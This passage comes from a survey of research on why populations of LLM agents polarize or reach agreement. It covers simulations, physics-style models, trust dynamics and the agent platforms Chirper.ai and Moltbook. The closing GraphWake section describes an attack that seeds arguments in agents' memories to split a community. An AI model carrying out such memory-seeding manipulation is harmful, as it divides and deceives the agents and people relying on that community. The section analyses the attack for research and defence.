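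The other settings changed at most the strength of the effect. It is doubtful that hubs did even that, because only the uncorrected share of within-group interactions changed. When hubs belong to one group, that group tends to send and receive more of the interactions, which raises the share expected within groups by chance. If one group sends 80% of interactions and receives 80% of them, at least 64% will be within groups under random mixing.

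The results differ more between the tests than within any one of them. All the hub networks had medium homophily, yet their within-group shares were between 69% and 76%, compared with 54.2% for the medium network in the homophily test. The researchers do not comment on this gap of at least 14.8 points. Which agents happen to hold which positions in the network may matter more than several of the settings they varied.

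The effect of feed size was small, and the audit does not correct its p-values for multiple comparisons. With a standard correction for the six comparisons of activity, memory and feed size, the effect of feed size on the within-group share would still be significant (uncorrected p = 0.003), but its effect on assortativity would not (uncorrected p = 0.014).

### A different answer five months later

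In October 2026, Ye and colleagues published a larger study of the same simulation with four language models. It is the most important evidence against the audit, because some of the earlier results for GPT-5.2 did not hold up. The table shows changes in stance assortativity.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of activity, 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
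| Memory window, 2 to 4 rounds | −0.009 | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed size, 5 to 10 posts | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.008 |
| Persona in prose instead of a list | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |

In May, a larger feed strengthened sorting and the chance of activity made no significant difference. In October, the chance of activity made a significant difference and feed size did not. The October study compares runs with matching random seeds, which makes small effects easier to detect, but this can't explain the reversal. The May test was sensitive enough to detect a feed-size effect of 0.030, so it should have detected the activity effect of 0.068 found in October. The October 95% confidence interval for feed size runs from −0.018 to 0.021, which excludes the May estimate of 0.030.

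Ye and colleagues describe the two papers as using the same simulation settings, so something else must have changed, perhaps the model behind OpenAI's service, the code or the particular network. The audit had warned that its null results did not prove robustness. That caution was justified for the chance of activity, and it should also have been applied to the positive result for feed size.

The October pattern is easier to understand. At a 0.3 chance of activity, an agent with eight neighbors has on average 2.4 active neighbors per round. If its feed covers two rounds, the feed will usually hold no more than five posts, so a limit of ten adds very little. More active neighbors or a longer window would give the agent more posts to choose from and more chances to find one it agrees with.

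The persona's format had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. One version lists the agent's details as bullet points, with its stance as a number and a key to the scale, and the other gives the same information in sentences. Agents chose the same type of action under both formats in 99.7% of paired decisions, but with sentences they directed more of their reposts and replies to other groups, and assortativity fell by 0.194. By comparison, assortativity differed by only 0.145 between low and high homophily in the May audit. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the format made practically no difference to assortativity. Michailidis and colleagues had already shown that a persona's content can decide the outcome, and for some models its format can matter too.

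Interaction between agents can enlarge such effects or remove them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents earn points, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when their persona was written in prose, but in only 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same switch changed cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. Switching from prose to a table had the reverse pattern, changing cooperation by 59 points against fixed opponents but by only about 1 point when two agents played each other. Testing a prompt on a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a group will be to its format.

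### What the auditors ask for, and the objections

The May audit sets stricter standards for more ambitious claims. A study that uses a simulation to suggest a hypothesis should at least show that the result does not depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model. A study that claims to explain why polarization occurs should also vary the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction and the environment. The strictest standard applies to advice about policy or platform design. Claims about LLM agents in general need evidence from several model families.

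Researchers should state their claim and choose the variations before they see the results, then report which findings held, which changed and which settings they left untested. The audit distinguishes settings with a counterpart in society, such as homophily, from those that belong only to the program, such as the layout of a persona. If a result changes with homophily, researchers can limit the claim to certain kinds of networks, but a result that changes with the layout reflects the program more than society.

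The paper answers three objections. One is that every method is sensitive to its settings, and the authors reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this and that LLM simulations need their own. Another is that these simulations should only generate hypotheses, and the authors reply that people already use them to evaluate policy. That use is a reason for stricter checks, but passing them doesn't show that a simulation's results apply to people, and the authors agree that this requires separate validation.

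The last objection is that the audit takes too many model calls. Repeating the five tests with two values each, in four models and with 30 runs per version, takes 720 runs including the baseline. At about 450 decisions per run, that is roughly 324,000 calls to a language model. The authors suggest testing only the settings most likely to affect the claim. But the audit changes one setting at a time, so it can't detect effects that appear only when settings are combined, such as a larger feed among more active agents. Testing every combination of the five settings would take 3,840 runs.

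The audit also leaves out the process Wang and colleagues set out to study. Its agents' stances are fixed, so it can't show opinions polarizing, and its feed shows neighbors' recent posts without filtering them by belief. The tests by Sarangi and colleagues do cover changing beliefs and filtered exposure, but they use only five runs per version and two language models.

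## Why some agent populations agree and others split

Agents in the Tsinghua simulation split into camps over gun control but all agreed that the Earth isn't flat, so the same procedure can lead to either outcome. Several studies have looked for the conditions that determine which outcome occurs, some by experimenting on groups of agents and some by mathematically modeling how one agent influences another.

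### Agreement on questions with a known answer

In one of the early experiments, agents tended to agree. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents discuss 15 topics on which the truth is known, such as global warming and the September 11 attacks. Each agent had a persona and a starting opinion from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), with two agents at each of the five positions. At each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reacted, so each agent read about ten tweets in a run. A second language model converted each reaction into a new opinion score for the reader.

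The groups discussed two versions of each topic, one stating the truth (global warming is real) and one stating the opposite (it is a conspiracy by governments). In some runs, the prompt also told agents to show confirmation bias. The weak prompt made them less likely to believe information that contradicted their beliefs, and the strong prompt told them to dismiss it completely. The table shows the final average opinion, followed by the standard deviation. These started at 0 and 1.49.

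| Confirmation bias in the prompt | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33, 0.60 | +0.52, 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96, 0.87 | +0.56, 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90, 1.24 | −0.10, 1.52 |

Without the instruction, the spread of opinions fell by more than half, and the agents mostly ended up on the side of the truth. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the language model's strong bias toward accurate information, which makes the model a poor stand-in for people who reject a scientific consensus.

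Besides their bias toward the truth, the agents had a bias toward rejecting claims in general, so they rejected false claims much more firmly than they accepted true ones. Their average shifts for true and false claims combine a movement of about 0.9 points toward the truth with one of about 0.4 points toward rejecting the claim, whether it was true or false. The prompts may have contributed to this second bias, since they always attributed the claim to a "Theory XYZ," which could sound dubious even when the claim is true.

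The confirmation-bias prompts seem mainly to have stopped the agents from converging. Chuang and colleagues describe the result as fragmentation, but the spread of opinions barely changed, from 1.49 at the start to 1.52 at the end. Two equal camps at the extremes would have a spread of 2.11. In runs where agents kept a summary of their experiences instead of a full list, the spread rose a little, to 1.65 for true claims. These results are weak signs of polarization in the sense of opinions moving apart.

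### Whether later models behave the same way

Later models have also mostly moved toward agreement when they discuss an issue without special instructions. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) tested five models on a network of two communities, one starting with low opinions and the other with high ones. By default, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. With confirmation bias in the prompt, agents in all five models roughly kept their starting opinions, which is consistent with interpreting the earlier experiment as a failure to converge.

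None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbor, even when its own opinion was strong. The paper concludes that default agents can't polarize spontaneously, because opinions won't move apart if nobody is pushed away. That conclusion is too broad, because opinions can also move apart when allies make each other more extreme. In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, agents became more extreme on fixed networks without being told to show confirmation bias, and the Tsinghua agents did so when they could drop their contacts.

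The network also affects how much agents converge, even when they are stubborn. Claude agents, which were more stubborn than DeepSeek agents, ended with an average opinion spread of 6.9 in a sparse ring, where each agent has only a few neighbors, and 0.2 when every agent could hear every other. For DeepSeek agents, the spread differed less between the two networks (4.9 and 3.6).

Training may partly explain why agents agree by default. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them helpful and safe, tend to seek consensus even without a persona. But if agents talk mostly within their own communities, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking could keep those communities apart.

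Models also differ in the positions their opinions are drawn toward. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) estimates a hidden "anchor" for each agent, a position the agent keeps returning to during deliberation. In some model families, the anchor is the agent's starting opinion, and the group follows the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, so its opinions stay within their initial range. In others, the anchor lies elsewhere, and support for the correct answer can end up outside that range.

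### Three agents under social pressure

The largest of these experiments borrows a model from physics to separate an agent's own leaning from its neighbors' influence. In *Physics of Agents*, Batu El, James Zou and colleagues describe a group of agents with the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnets. In a magnet, each atom points up or down and its neighbors influence which. In the group, each agent i has an opinion sᵢ of +1 or −1, and a score called the energy measures how much social pressure the arrangement of opinions creates:

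E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ gᵢ sᵢ

The first sum runs over pairs of agents and the second over single agents. Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 if two agents don't communicate. The number gᵢ is agent i's leaning on the question, given its persona. Energy is low when friends agree, opponents disagree and agents follow their own leanings.

Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, with no leanings of their own.

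| Ties | Energy if all three agree | Energy if A and B agree but C does not |
|---|---|---|
| All friendly | −3 | +1 |
| A and B friendly, C unfriendly with both | +1 | −3 |
| A and C unfriendly, the other two ties friendly | −1 | −1 |

The first network favors consensus and the second favors two camps. In the third, no arrangement of opinions satisfies every tie, a conflict physicists call frustration. If A agrees with B and B agrees with C, then A has to agree with C despite their unfriendly tie.

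The update rule, named after the physicist Roy Glauber, turns this pressure into a probability. Each time an agent reconsiders, it takes the opinion +1 with probability:

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^−h), where h = β × Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ

The sum adds the opinions of the agent's friends and subtracts those of its opponents, and β sets how strongly these opinions count. Suppose A and B are C's friends, both hold +1, β is 1 and C has no leaning of its own. Then h is 2, and C has an 88% chance of also choosing +1. If C leans toward −1 with a leaning of −1, the chance falls to 73%. If A and B are instead C's opponents and C has no leaning, it is 12%.

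With β at 0.1, C would join its two friends only 55% of the time, close to a coin toss. Physicists would say the group has a high temperature, meaning that randomness overwhelms influence. At a low temperature, a few neighbors who agree are less likely to change their minds, so their agreement persists and spreads.

Agents with a strong shared leaning can appear to reach consensus even if they don't influence each other. If the three agents had no ties but each had a leaning of 3, each would choose +1 about 95% of the time, and all three would agree about 86% of the time. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds this pattern in agents on a grid, where the bias they share from running on the same model can outweigh their neighbors' influence. In that case, agreement among many agents is no better evidence than one agent giving the same answer many times.

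### What happened in 10,000 communities

Zou and colleagues ran more than 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents. The main 9,600 groups cover every combination of four small models, 60 questions and ten networks, with each combination run four times. Forty of the questions are mathematics problems with two possible answers, and 20 are political statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy." For the political statements, the agents' personas come from survey data on real people.

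The agents exchange two-sentence messages for eight rounds. Each agent reads the latest messages in two lists, one from sources it tends to agree with and one from sources it tends to disagree with. The program then prompts the model for the agent's answer five times. The agent's opinion is the average of these votes, so four votes of +1 and one of −1 give an opinion of +0.6.

A group's net opinion is the average of its agents' opinions, and its conviction is the average of the squared opinions. If all agents hold +1, both are 1, and the group has reached consensus. If half hold +1 and half hold −1, the net opinion is 0 but conviction is still 1, and the group is polarized. If half hold +0.2 and half hold −0.2, the net opinion is 0 and conviction is only 0.04, so the group is indifferent.

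Conviction rose over the eight rounds in all four models, on both kinds of question. Indifferent groups were most common in the early rounds, and the share of groups in consensus grew steadily. Zou and colleagues also found that the groups' fitted temperatures were low enough for agreement to reinforce itself, which is consistent with the rise in conviction.

Zou and colleagues set the boundaries between the three regimes separately for each model and type of question, so that about a third of all observations fall in each regime. On political statements, for example, a group with full conviction and an 80–20 split counts as a consensus if it runs on GPT-4o-mini but as polarized if it runs on Llama. A GPT-4o-mini group counts as "indifferent" whenever its conviction is below 0.96. That includes a group in which 29 agents give the same answer five times out of five and the other three give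 it four times out of five. Researchers can therefore use the regimes to track how a group changes over time, but not to measure how common polarization is among LLM agents or which model polarizes most.

The choice of questions also matters. Zou and colleagues first asked the agents each question repeatedly without interaction, and kept the questions whose answers varied most. This made influence easier to observe but removed many questions on which a shared bias would have settled the answer from the start. On the remaining questions, rules without interaction predicted changes of opinion no better than chance in three of the four models. Shared bias may well matter more on questions outside this selection.

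### Why friendly ties dominated

Friends and opponents did not influence the agents equally strongly. The simple Glauber rule assumes that they do, in opposite directions, and it scored only 54% for Llama on political statements, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When Zou and colleagues let the two kinds of tie have different strengths, the rule scored between 75% and 86% across models and question types.

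The estimated strengths for political statements differ between models. The table applies them to the three-agent example, again assuming that C has no leaning of its own.

| Model | Chance that C joins two friends who agree | Chance that C joins two opponents who agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | over 99% | 28% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 88% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 65% |

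Only GPT-4o-mini agents clearly moved away from opponents. Gemma and Llama agents were more likely than not to join them, even though the prompt described those opponents as sources the persona tends to disagree with. Unfriendly ties are therefore usually too weak to keep two camps apart. However, Zou and colleagues note that a division can last if the agents' own leanings are strong and opposed. The Amsterdam personas, which listed people to love and hate, probably created such leanings.

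The fitted rule predicts the overall mix of outcomes better than the outcome for a particular group. Repeated runs with the same personas, question and network often ended differently. Many agents also switched back and forth, perhaps partly because they all answered at once. If two friends disagree and each adopts the other's opinion in the same round, they still disagree in the next. Results for the rule's predictions were broadly similar when GPT-4o-mini agents reconsidered at random times instead.

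The rule also worked for more capable models. It scored 81.9% on political statements in groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Toward the truth, or to the right

Interaction helped on the mathematics problems, which agents answered quickly without working through them. More groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse, and in all four models, a friend with the correct answer had more influence than a friend with the wrong one. This resembles the agreement on factual claims in the experiment by Chuang and colleagues, but here we can trace part of the agreement to correct agents influencing the others.

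Three of the four models shifted to the right on political statements, even though these have no correct answer. Zou and colleagues used 12 statements, six where agreeing is the left-leaning answer and six where it is the right-leaning one, so that a general tendency to agree would cancel out. The share of groups that leaned right rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini. It stayed close to 53% for Llama.

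The evidence for a rightward shift is strongest for Gemma, where 23% of groups switched from left to right and only 1% switched the other way. GPT-4o-mini's 7-point increase is less convincing because each statement accounts for about 8% of the groups, so a single statement on which every group switched could produce the whole increase. The Tsinghua agents that ran on GPT-3.5 drifted left.

### When trust changes too

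In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, ties are friendly or unfriendly from the start and never change. But people also decide whom to trust based on what others say. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) model a population where opinions and trust change together.

At each step, one agent states an opinion on a yes-or-no issue and another listens. The listener doesn't know who is right. Let p be the chance it gives to the speaker's claim being true, and q the chance it gives to the speaker stating the opposite of the truth. The listener expects to hear this claim with probability:

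Z = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term covers a true claim from a speaker who reports correctly, and the second a false claim from one who doesn't. The core update then changes the listener's opinion and its distrust of the speaker together:

change in opinion, toward the speaker ∝ (1 − 2q) × g(h₁) / Z

change in distrust ∝ (1 − 2p) × g(h₂) / Z

h₁ and h₂ are p and q converted to the scale of a normal distribution, and g is the height of the bell curve at each of these values. g is highest when the listener is unsure, so the less certain of the two judgments changes more. Dividing by Z makes the changes larger when the statement is surprising.

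The signs of 1 − 2q and 1 − 2p determine which way opinion and distrust move. If q is above one half, 1 − 2q is negative and the opinion moves away from the speaker. If p is above one half, the listener already tends to agree, so 1 − 2p is negative and distrust falls. The following table applies Bayes' rule to the same assumptions. The full model updates opinion and trust scores instead of these percentages, but in the same directions.

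| Belief in the claim before | Chance that the speaker is wrong, before | Belief in the claim after | Chance that the speaker is wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 63% | 37% |
| 70% | 80% | 37% | 63% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 90% |

In the third row, a listener who thought a claim was probably true comes to doubt it because a distrusted speaker supports it.

Two agents who happen to agree on one issue start to trust each other, so they influence each other on other issues and agree more often. Agents who disagree lose trust in each other, and each then learns the opposite of what the other says. If A and B trust each other and both distrust C, their opinions become more alike while C's move away from them. This is the second network in the three-agent table, where two camps have the lowest energy, but here the interaction itself creates the unfriendly ties.

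Caticha and colleagues simulated this rule in eight populations of 400 agents, which started with random opinions and trust. Each population ended up divided into two camps whose members agreed with and trusted each other and distrusted the other camp. No agent belonged to a labeled group or had any bias toward one.

In a separate set of simulations, each agent had one of two meaningless labels, and some agents were more tolerant of speakers who shared their label. If enough agents had this bias, trust split by label. Depending on how strong and common the bias was, opinions either split by label too or remained split in a way unrelated to the labels.

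The rule did not always lead to polarization. When enough agents overestimated how much they agreed with everyone, regardless of label, trust spread through the population and opinions converged. Many language models are agreeable by default, which might have a similar effect.

### How far the trust model applies to LLM agents

The large populations in this study consist of simple learners, not LLM agents. Each issue is represented by a list of 30 numbers, which a learner weights and adds to reach a yes or no. A run with 400 learners takes 79.8 million updates, so calling a language model for each one would be impractical.

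Caticha and colleagues tested whether one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, changes its opinions and trust as the rule predicts. In the opinion test, the model reads six invented records about a question, such as which of two canal locks opened first, and is told how many of an analyst's last 20 answers were correct (0, 4, 10, 16 or 20). The researchers add records until the model reverses its answer, once with a statement from the analyst and once without. The difference between the two counts measures how far the statement moved the model's opinion. The opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements.

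The trust test uses mild topics, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. The model has an opinion on the topic and reads several earlier statements by another agent. It rates how likely that agent's judgment is to be sound, from 0 to 100, then rates it again after reading a new statement that agrees or disagrees with the model's opinion. Trust changed in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 measurements.

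These results support both parts of the mechanism, that agreement builds trust and that distrust can reverse influence. But the opinion test gives the model an unusually good reason to move away from a speaker, because an analyst who has been wrong on all 20 two-answer questions is as informative as one who has always been right. Political opponents rarely have such a record, and Zou and colleagues found little repulsion when the prompt said only that an agent tends to disagree with someone. Neither test has agents interact over many rounds, so the evidence that LLM agents would form two camps this way is still indirect.

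Lasting distrust could split a population even when agents don't choose their contacts. The Tsinghua agents did not form balanced camps when they talked with random partners, but the simple learners did, even though any agent could meet any other. The simple learners remember whom they distrust, so an opponent's message doesn't pull them toward the middle. An LLM simulation with random partners and a lasting record of trust would test whether this memory is enough to produce balanced camps.

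### Similar and varied personalities

The agents' personalities can also affect whether a population divides. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100 agents with different mixes of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). He varied the average level of each trait separately from how much the agents differed. The agents discussed six contested topics on a network where they could follow and unfollow each other and where the feed mildly favored posts by like-minded users.

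Populations with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less segregated into camps. Populations whose agents had similar personalities tended to become what Bin Tareaf calls consensual echo chambers, in which agents agree and mostly hear views they share. Some of the difference in segregation may be due to chance, since most random contacts are like-minded when nearly everyone agrees.

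More openness increased polarization when agreeableness was low and reduced it when agreeableness was high. Bin Tareaf found the same interaction in a second family of models, but warns that a few influential observations drive the estimate for the main family. The interaction could help explain why studies that vary a single trait have conflicting results. It also means that a label such as "open-minded" won't have the same effect in every population.

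### How the number of agents changes the result

A larger group can reach a different result even if the model, the prompt and the rules stay the same. Flint and colleagues studied this with a naming game in which two random agents each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The agents remember their last five encounters. The game does have rewards, but they are the same for both players, so neither gains at the other's expense.

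Some of the results would be hard to predict from single agents. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay," and small groups follow that preference, but groups of six or more settle on "gay." Single agents of Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama have nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his," but in populations of 24 agents, Qwen and Phi settle on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama settle on "his."

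The winning word generally becomes more predictable as the group grows. A simple vote shows how large the effect of size can be. If each agent independently chooses a word with 55% probability, that word wins a majority about 57% of the time among three agents, 84% among 101 and almost always among 1,001. A reversal like Llama's requires another cause, such as agents choosing differently once they have past encounters to remember.

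Whether a population agrees at all can also depend on its size. Almost all populations settled on one word, but large Llama populations did not when the choices were "old" and "young" or "less" and "more." For most of these simulations, the researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then used those probabilities instead of calling the model again. They checked that the results closely matched direct runs.

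Choosing a word is much simpler than forming a political opinion, so the thresholds won't carry over to other simulations. The results still make it risky to apply findings from Chuang and colleagues' ten agents to a platform with thousands. But population size doesn't always matter. Doubling the Tsinghua population to 2,000 didn't remove the division, and increasing the number of simple learners from 40 to 60 barely changed their collective state.

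### Conditions for splitting and agreement

The evidence links the following conditions to one outcome or the other.

| Condition | Usual result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows or can recognize a correct answer | Agreement | Chuang and colleagues; the Tsinghua flat-Earth run |
| Agents are drawn even to neighbors they usually disagree with | Agreement | Zou and colleagues; *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* |
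| Prompts tell agents to dismiss contrary information | Existing differences persist | Chuang and colleagues; *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* |
| Personas give agents strong, opposed and fixed loyalties | A divided network | The persona experiments on the Amsterdam platform |
| Agents can drop opponents, or mostly read similar views | Camps or more extreme opinions | The Tsinghua control; the exposure tests on fixed networks |
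| Distrusted speakers push listeners away | Two camps | Caticha and colleagues, with simple learners |

The effect of confirmation-bias prompts has the broadest support, since it appears in GPT-3.5 and five later models. It is also the least surprising, because the prompt practically describes the result. The effect of dropping opponents is more informative, since the Tsinghua prompts contain no instruction to form two camps, but the evidence comes mainly from one control experiment.

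These conditions can also weaken each other's effects. Agents that can cut ties with those who disagree have less reason to do so if everyone accepts the same fact. An agreeable model may bring two communities together only if the communities still talk to each other. These interactions could explain why similar agents agree in one study and split in another. To test this, researchers could run the same agents on factual and political questions, with and without the freedom to change contacts, and repeat the comparison with several models and group sizes.

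## Chirper.ai and Moltbook, social platforms populated by AI agents

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and stopped the agents after a set number of rounds. Chirper.ai and Moltbook are public websites where LLM agents keep posting for months, and researchers study the records afterward. The records show how agents behave outside a designed experiment, but it is harder to tell what caused the behavior.

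### Who follows whom on Chirper.ai

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, EACL 2026) analyzed 7 million English posts and more than a million interactions by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a site similar to Twitter, from April 2023 to May 2024. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which also studied the site, explains that a person writes a short description of each agent, and the platform runs the agent using a pool of language models. The platform repeatedly prompts the model to choose an action, such as posting, replying, liking, looking at trending posts, or following and unfollowing others. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions.

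Agents on Chirper.ai resemble the accounts they follow. They may choose similar accounts (homophily), or they may become more similar after following (social influence). Hashemi and Macy use timing to distinguish these explanations. They represent the content of each agent's posts as a vector of 384 numbers and compare two agents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the posts are unrelated.

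The paper measures homophily when agents form ties. On average, agents were 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to accounts they did not follow. The paper describes this as a 1.91 times greater tendency to follow similar agents, but the calculation compares similarities, not probabilities. The formula averages an agent's posts, apparently including those written after the follow, so some of the measured similarity may come from later influence.

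To measure influence, they track how the similarity between neighbors changes with the age of their tie. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year, both for agents with a description and for the 4,805 without one. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, it must have started at 0.17 or below, so these neighbors were not very alike at first.

Other processes could produce the same increase. Agents can unfollow accounts, so the ties that last a year may be the ones between agents who suited each other from the start. Or all agents may have drifted toward a common style, whether or not they followed each other. Hashemi and Macy found that a commercial detector recognized the posts as AI-written more easily over time, which is consistent with this drift. Comparing these pairs with agents that never followed each other would help test for it. Hashemi and Macy call their analysis descriptive, not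 causal.

Predictions of an agent's political side from its description alone were 63% accurate. Adding its neighbors' posts and opinions raised accuracy to 68%. The test set had about 200 agents, so the gain is roughly ten more correct predictions. Homophily alone could explain the gain, because when agents choose like-minded neighbors, those neighbors' views help predict their own.

### Political leaning and the polarization score

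To measure ideology, Hashemi and Macy selected 168,591 posts containing political terms. They had GPT-4o mini label each post three times, prompted to act as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, and they kept the majority label. People labeled the posts that had no majority. In a sample of 5,000 posts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched these about 95% of the time. An agent's leaning is the average score of its political posts, with +1 for liberal, 0 for moderate and −1 for conservative.

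The network analysis includes only agents with at least five political posts and a score at least 0.25 away from zero. That leaves 1,678 liberals and 310 conservatives. The cutoff removes moderates, so the network can't show whether moderates became less common.

| Measure | Human networks | Network generated by a language model | Chirper.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group ties, relative to chance | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
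| Same-group ties, relative to chance | 1.40 | 1.69 | 1.23 |
| Assortativity | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Polarization | 0.33–0.42 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The third column comes from earlier research in which a language model decided who would be connected, without any interaction between agents. Hashemi and Macy conclude that Chirper.ai agents cluster less by group but are more polarized, and leave the apparent contradiction to future research.

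Much of it disappears once we account for the size of the groups. The polarization score measures how far an agent's ties lean to one side, compared with an even split. With a share l of ties on the liberal side, it appears to be:

polarization = 2 × |l − 0.5|

Liberals make up 84% of this network. If agents followed each other at random, the score would be about 2 × 0.34, or 0.69. On a platform with only liberals, it would be 1. The observed 0.78 is therefore weak evidence of division.

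The other measures are consistent with this. About 9% of ties cross between the groups, roughly a third of the 26% expected if agents followed one another at random. This gives an E–I index of about −0.82, almost the same as in the Amsterdam simulation. But assortativity, which also corrects for how many ties each group has, is only 0.13. Both figures can be right if liberals hold about 94% of all tie ends. Assuming that each group sends and receives similar shares of the ties, around four-fifths of conservatives' ties would then be with liberals. Conservatives still favor one another, since 94% of their ties would be with liberals if they had no preference. But the network looks more like one large liberal population with a conservative minority mixed into it than like two separate groups.

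The political results also combine the whole year into one network, so they don't show agents' views moving apart.

Hashemi and Macy also report a division over humans, with agents' average stances in posts about humans clustering near −1 (negative) and +1 (positive). An agent with only one positive or negative post on the subject automatically averages −1 or +1, so the clusters may partly reflect agents who rarely discussed it. The most hostile hashtag, which called for killing all humans, involved only 91 agents, compared with 1,833 for one about AI rights.

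### Chain of Social Thought

Hashemi and Macy also tested a way to reduce harmful posts, which they call Chain of Social Thought. They added one sentence to the prompt, asking the agent to consider, before it answers, how its post can affect others' emotions.

They divided 500 agents that had written toxic posts evenly into two groups and asked each agent whether it would share one of its toxic posts again. Only the treatment group got the extra sentence. Treated agents were 43% less willing to share the post (p < 0.05). If half of the control group had agreed, for example, a relative reduction of 43% would mean that about 29% of the treated agents did.

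The comparison is randomized only if the agents were assigned to groups at random, but the groups did start with nearly identical average toxicity (0.265 and 0.268). The larger problem is that Hashemi and Macy asked the agents about their intentions and did not measure what the agents posted later. The added sentence also hints at the desired answer, much like the open-mindedness prompt in the Tsinghua simulation. A less toxic post can be just as partisan, so the test doesn't show that the prompt would reduce polarization.

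### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026. Its agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on posts and vote them up or down. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) count 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents up to October 6. The number of weekly active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 soon after the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

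In *MoltNet*, a dataset covering the first month, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much less conflict in agents' comments than in human comments on Reddit. *Form Without Function* (2026) also reports that agents rarely argue. Conflict rose from 3.6% of comments to 13.7% when the original post was hostile. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, though a provocative topic could cause both the hostile post and the hostile replies.

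Evidence on influence from Moltbook contradicts the Chirper.ai result. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined nearly 39,000 authors on the platform. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, the researchers found that an agent's posts did not become more similar to content it had just commented on, and that no echo chambers formed. This result concerns the content of posts in general, so agents could still have held opposing views on the same topic.

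Differences between the two platforms might explain the disagreement. Chirper.ai agents choose whom to follow and had a year to become alike, whereas the Moltbook study covers the first weeks of a site where most posts receive no comments. The Chirper.ai analysis also has no comparison group, which may matter just as much.

### GraphWake

Bu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine whether an outsider could polarize a community like Moltbook. *GraphWake* proposes an attack that spreads arguments through the agents' memories. The attacker first gives a few agents arguments for opinions they already hold, which the agents store. Later, the attacker starts a neutral discussion that prompts those agents to recall and repeat the arguments. Other agents then read, remember and repeat them. Because different agents receive arguments for different sides, the repetition drives the camps apart instead of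 moving everyone in one direction.

Bu and colleagues tested the attack in a simulation, not on the live site. They took eight discussion questions from Moltbook, such as what it means for an agent to "want" something, along with the personas and histories of agents that had discussed them. They rebuilt each group with 30 to 50 agents and ran five rounds, with the attacker targeting 10% of the agents. The results are not evidence that Moltbook's communities have polarized.

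One of their two measures, an adapted Esteban–Ray index, combines the size of the camps with the distance between them:

ER = a × b × (a + b) × d

Here a and b are the shares of agents who support and oppose a view, and d is the distance between their average scores on a scale from −1 to +1. The index rose from 0.130 without the attack to 0.213 with it. If the agents were split into two equal camps, this would mean the distance between the camps grew from 0.52 to 0.85, out of a maximum of 2. The variance of opinions rose from 0.098 to 0.146. Both measures increased in 44 of 48 combinations of question, language model and memory system.

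Polarization rose even though the program showed every agent a roughly equal number of posts from each side, so the increase did not require an echo chamber. Most of it came from agents the attacker had not targeted. When Bu and colleagues hid the targeted agents' posts from everyone else, the Esteban–Ray index stayed near its baseline on both questions they tested, but variance did so on only one. On the other question, variance still rose by 0.031, compared with an average rise of 0.048 under the full attack. The paper's statement that blocking the spread largely removes the increase is therefore too strong for variance.

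The scoring could inflate the effect. A post that takes no position scores 0, so if a discussion leads more agents to state views they already have, both measures can rise without any agent changing its view. The blocking test is some evidence against this explanation, if the other agents could still see the attacker's discussion posts.

The cascade seems unlikely to work on Moltbook if agents there don't adopt what they read. The simulated agents saw 12 posts from a focused discussion each round. In the MoltNet data, by contrast, 66% of posts received no comments and only 0.5% of conversations went beyond direct replies to a post. GraphWake also adds an attacker trying to cause division, so only its runs without the attack resemble a baseline without competition.

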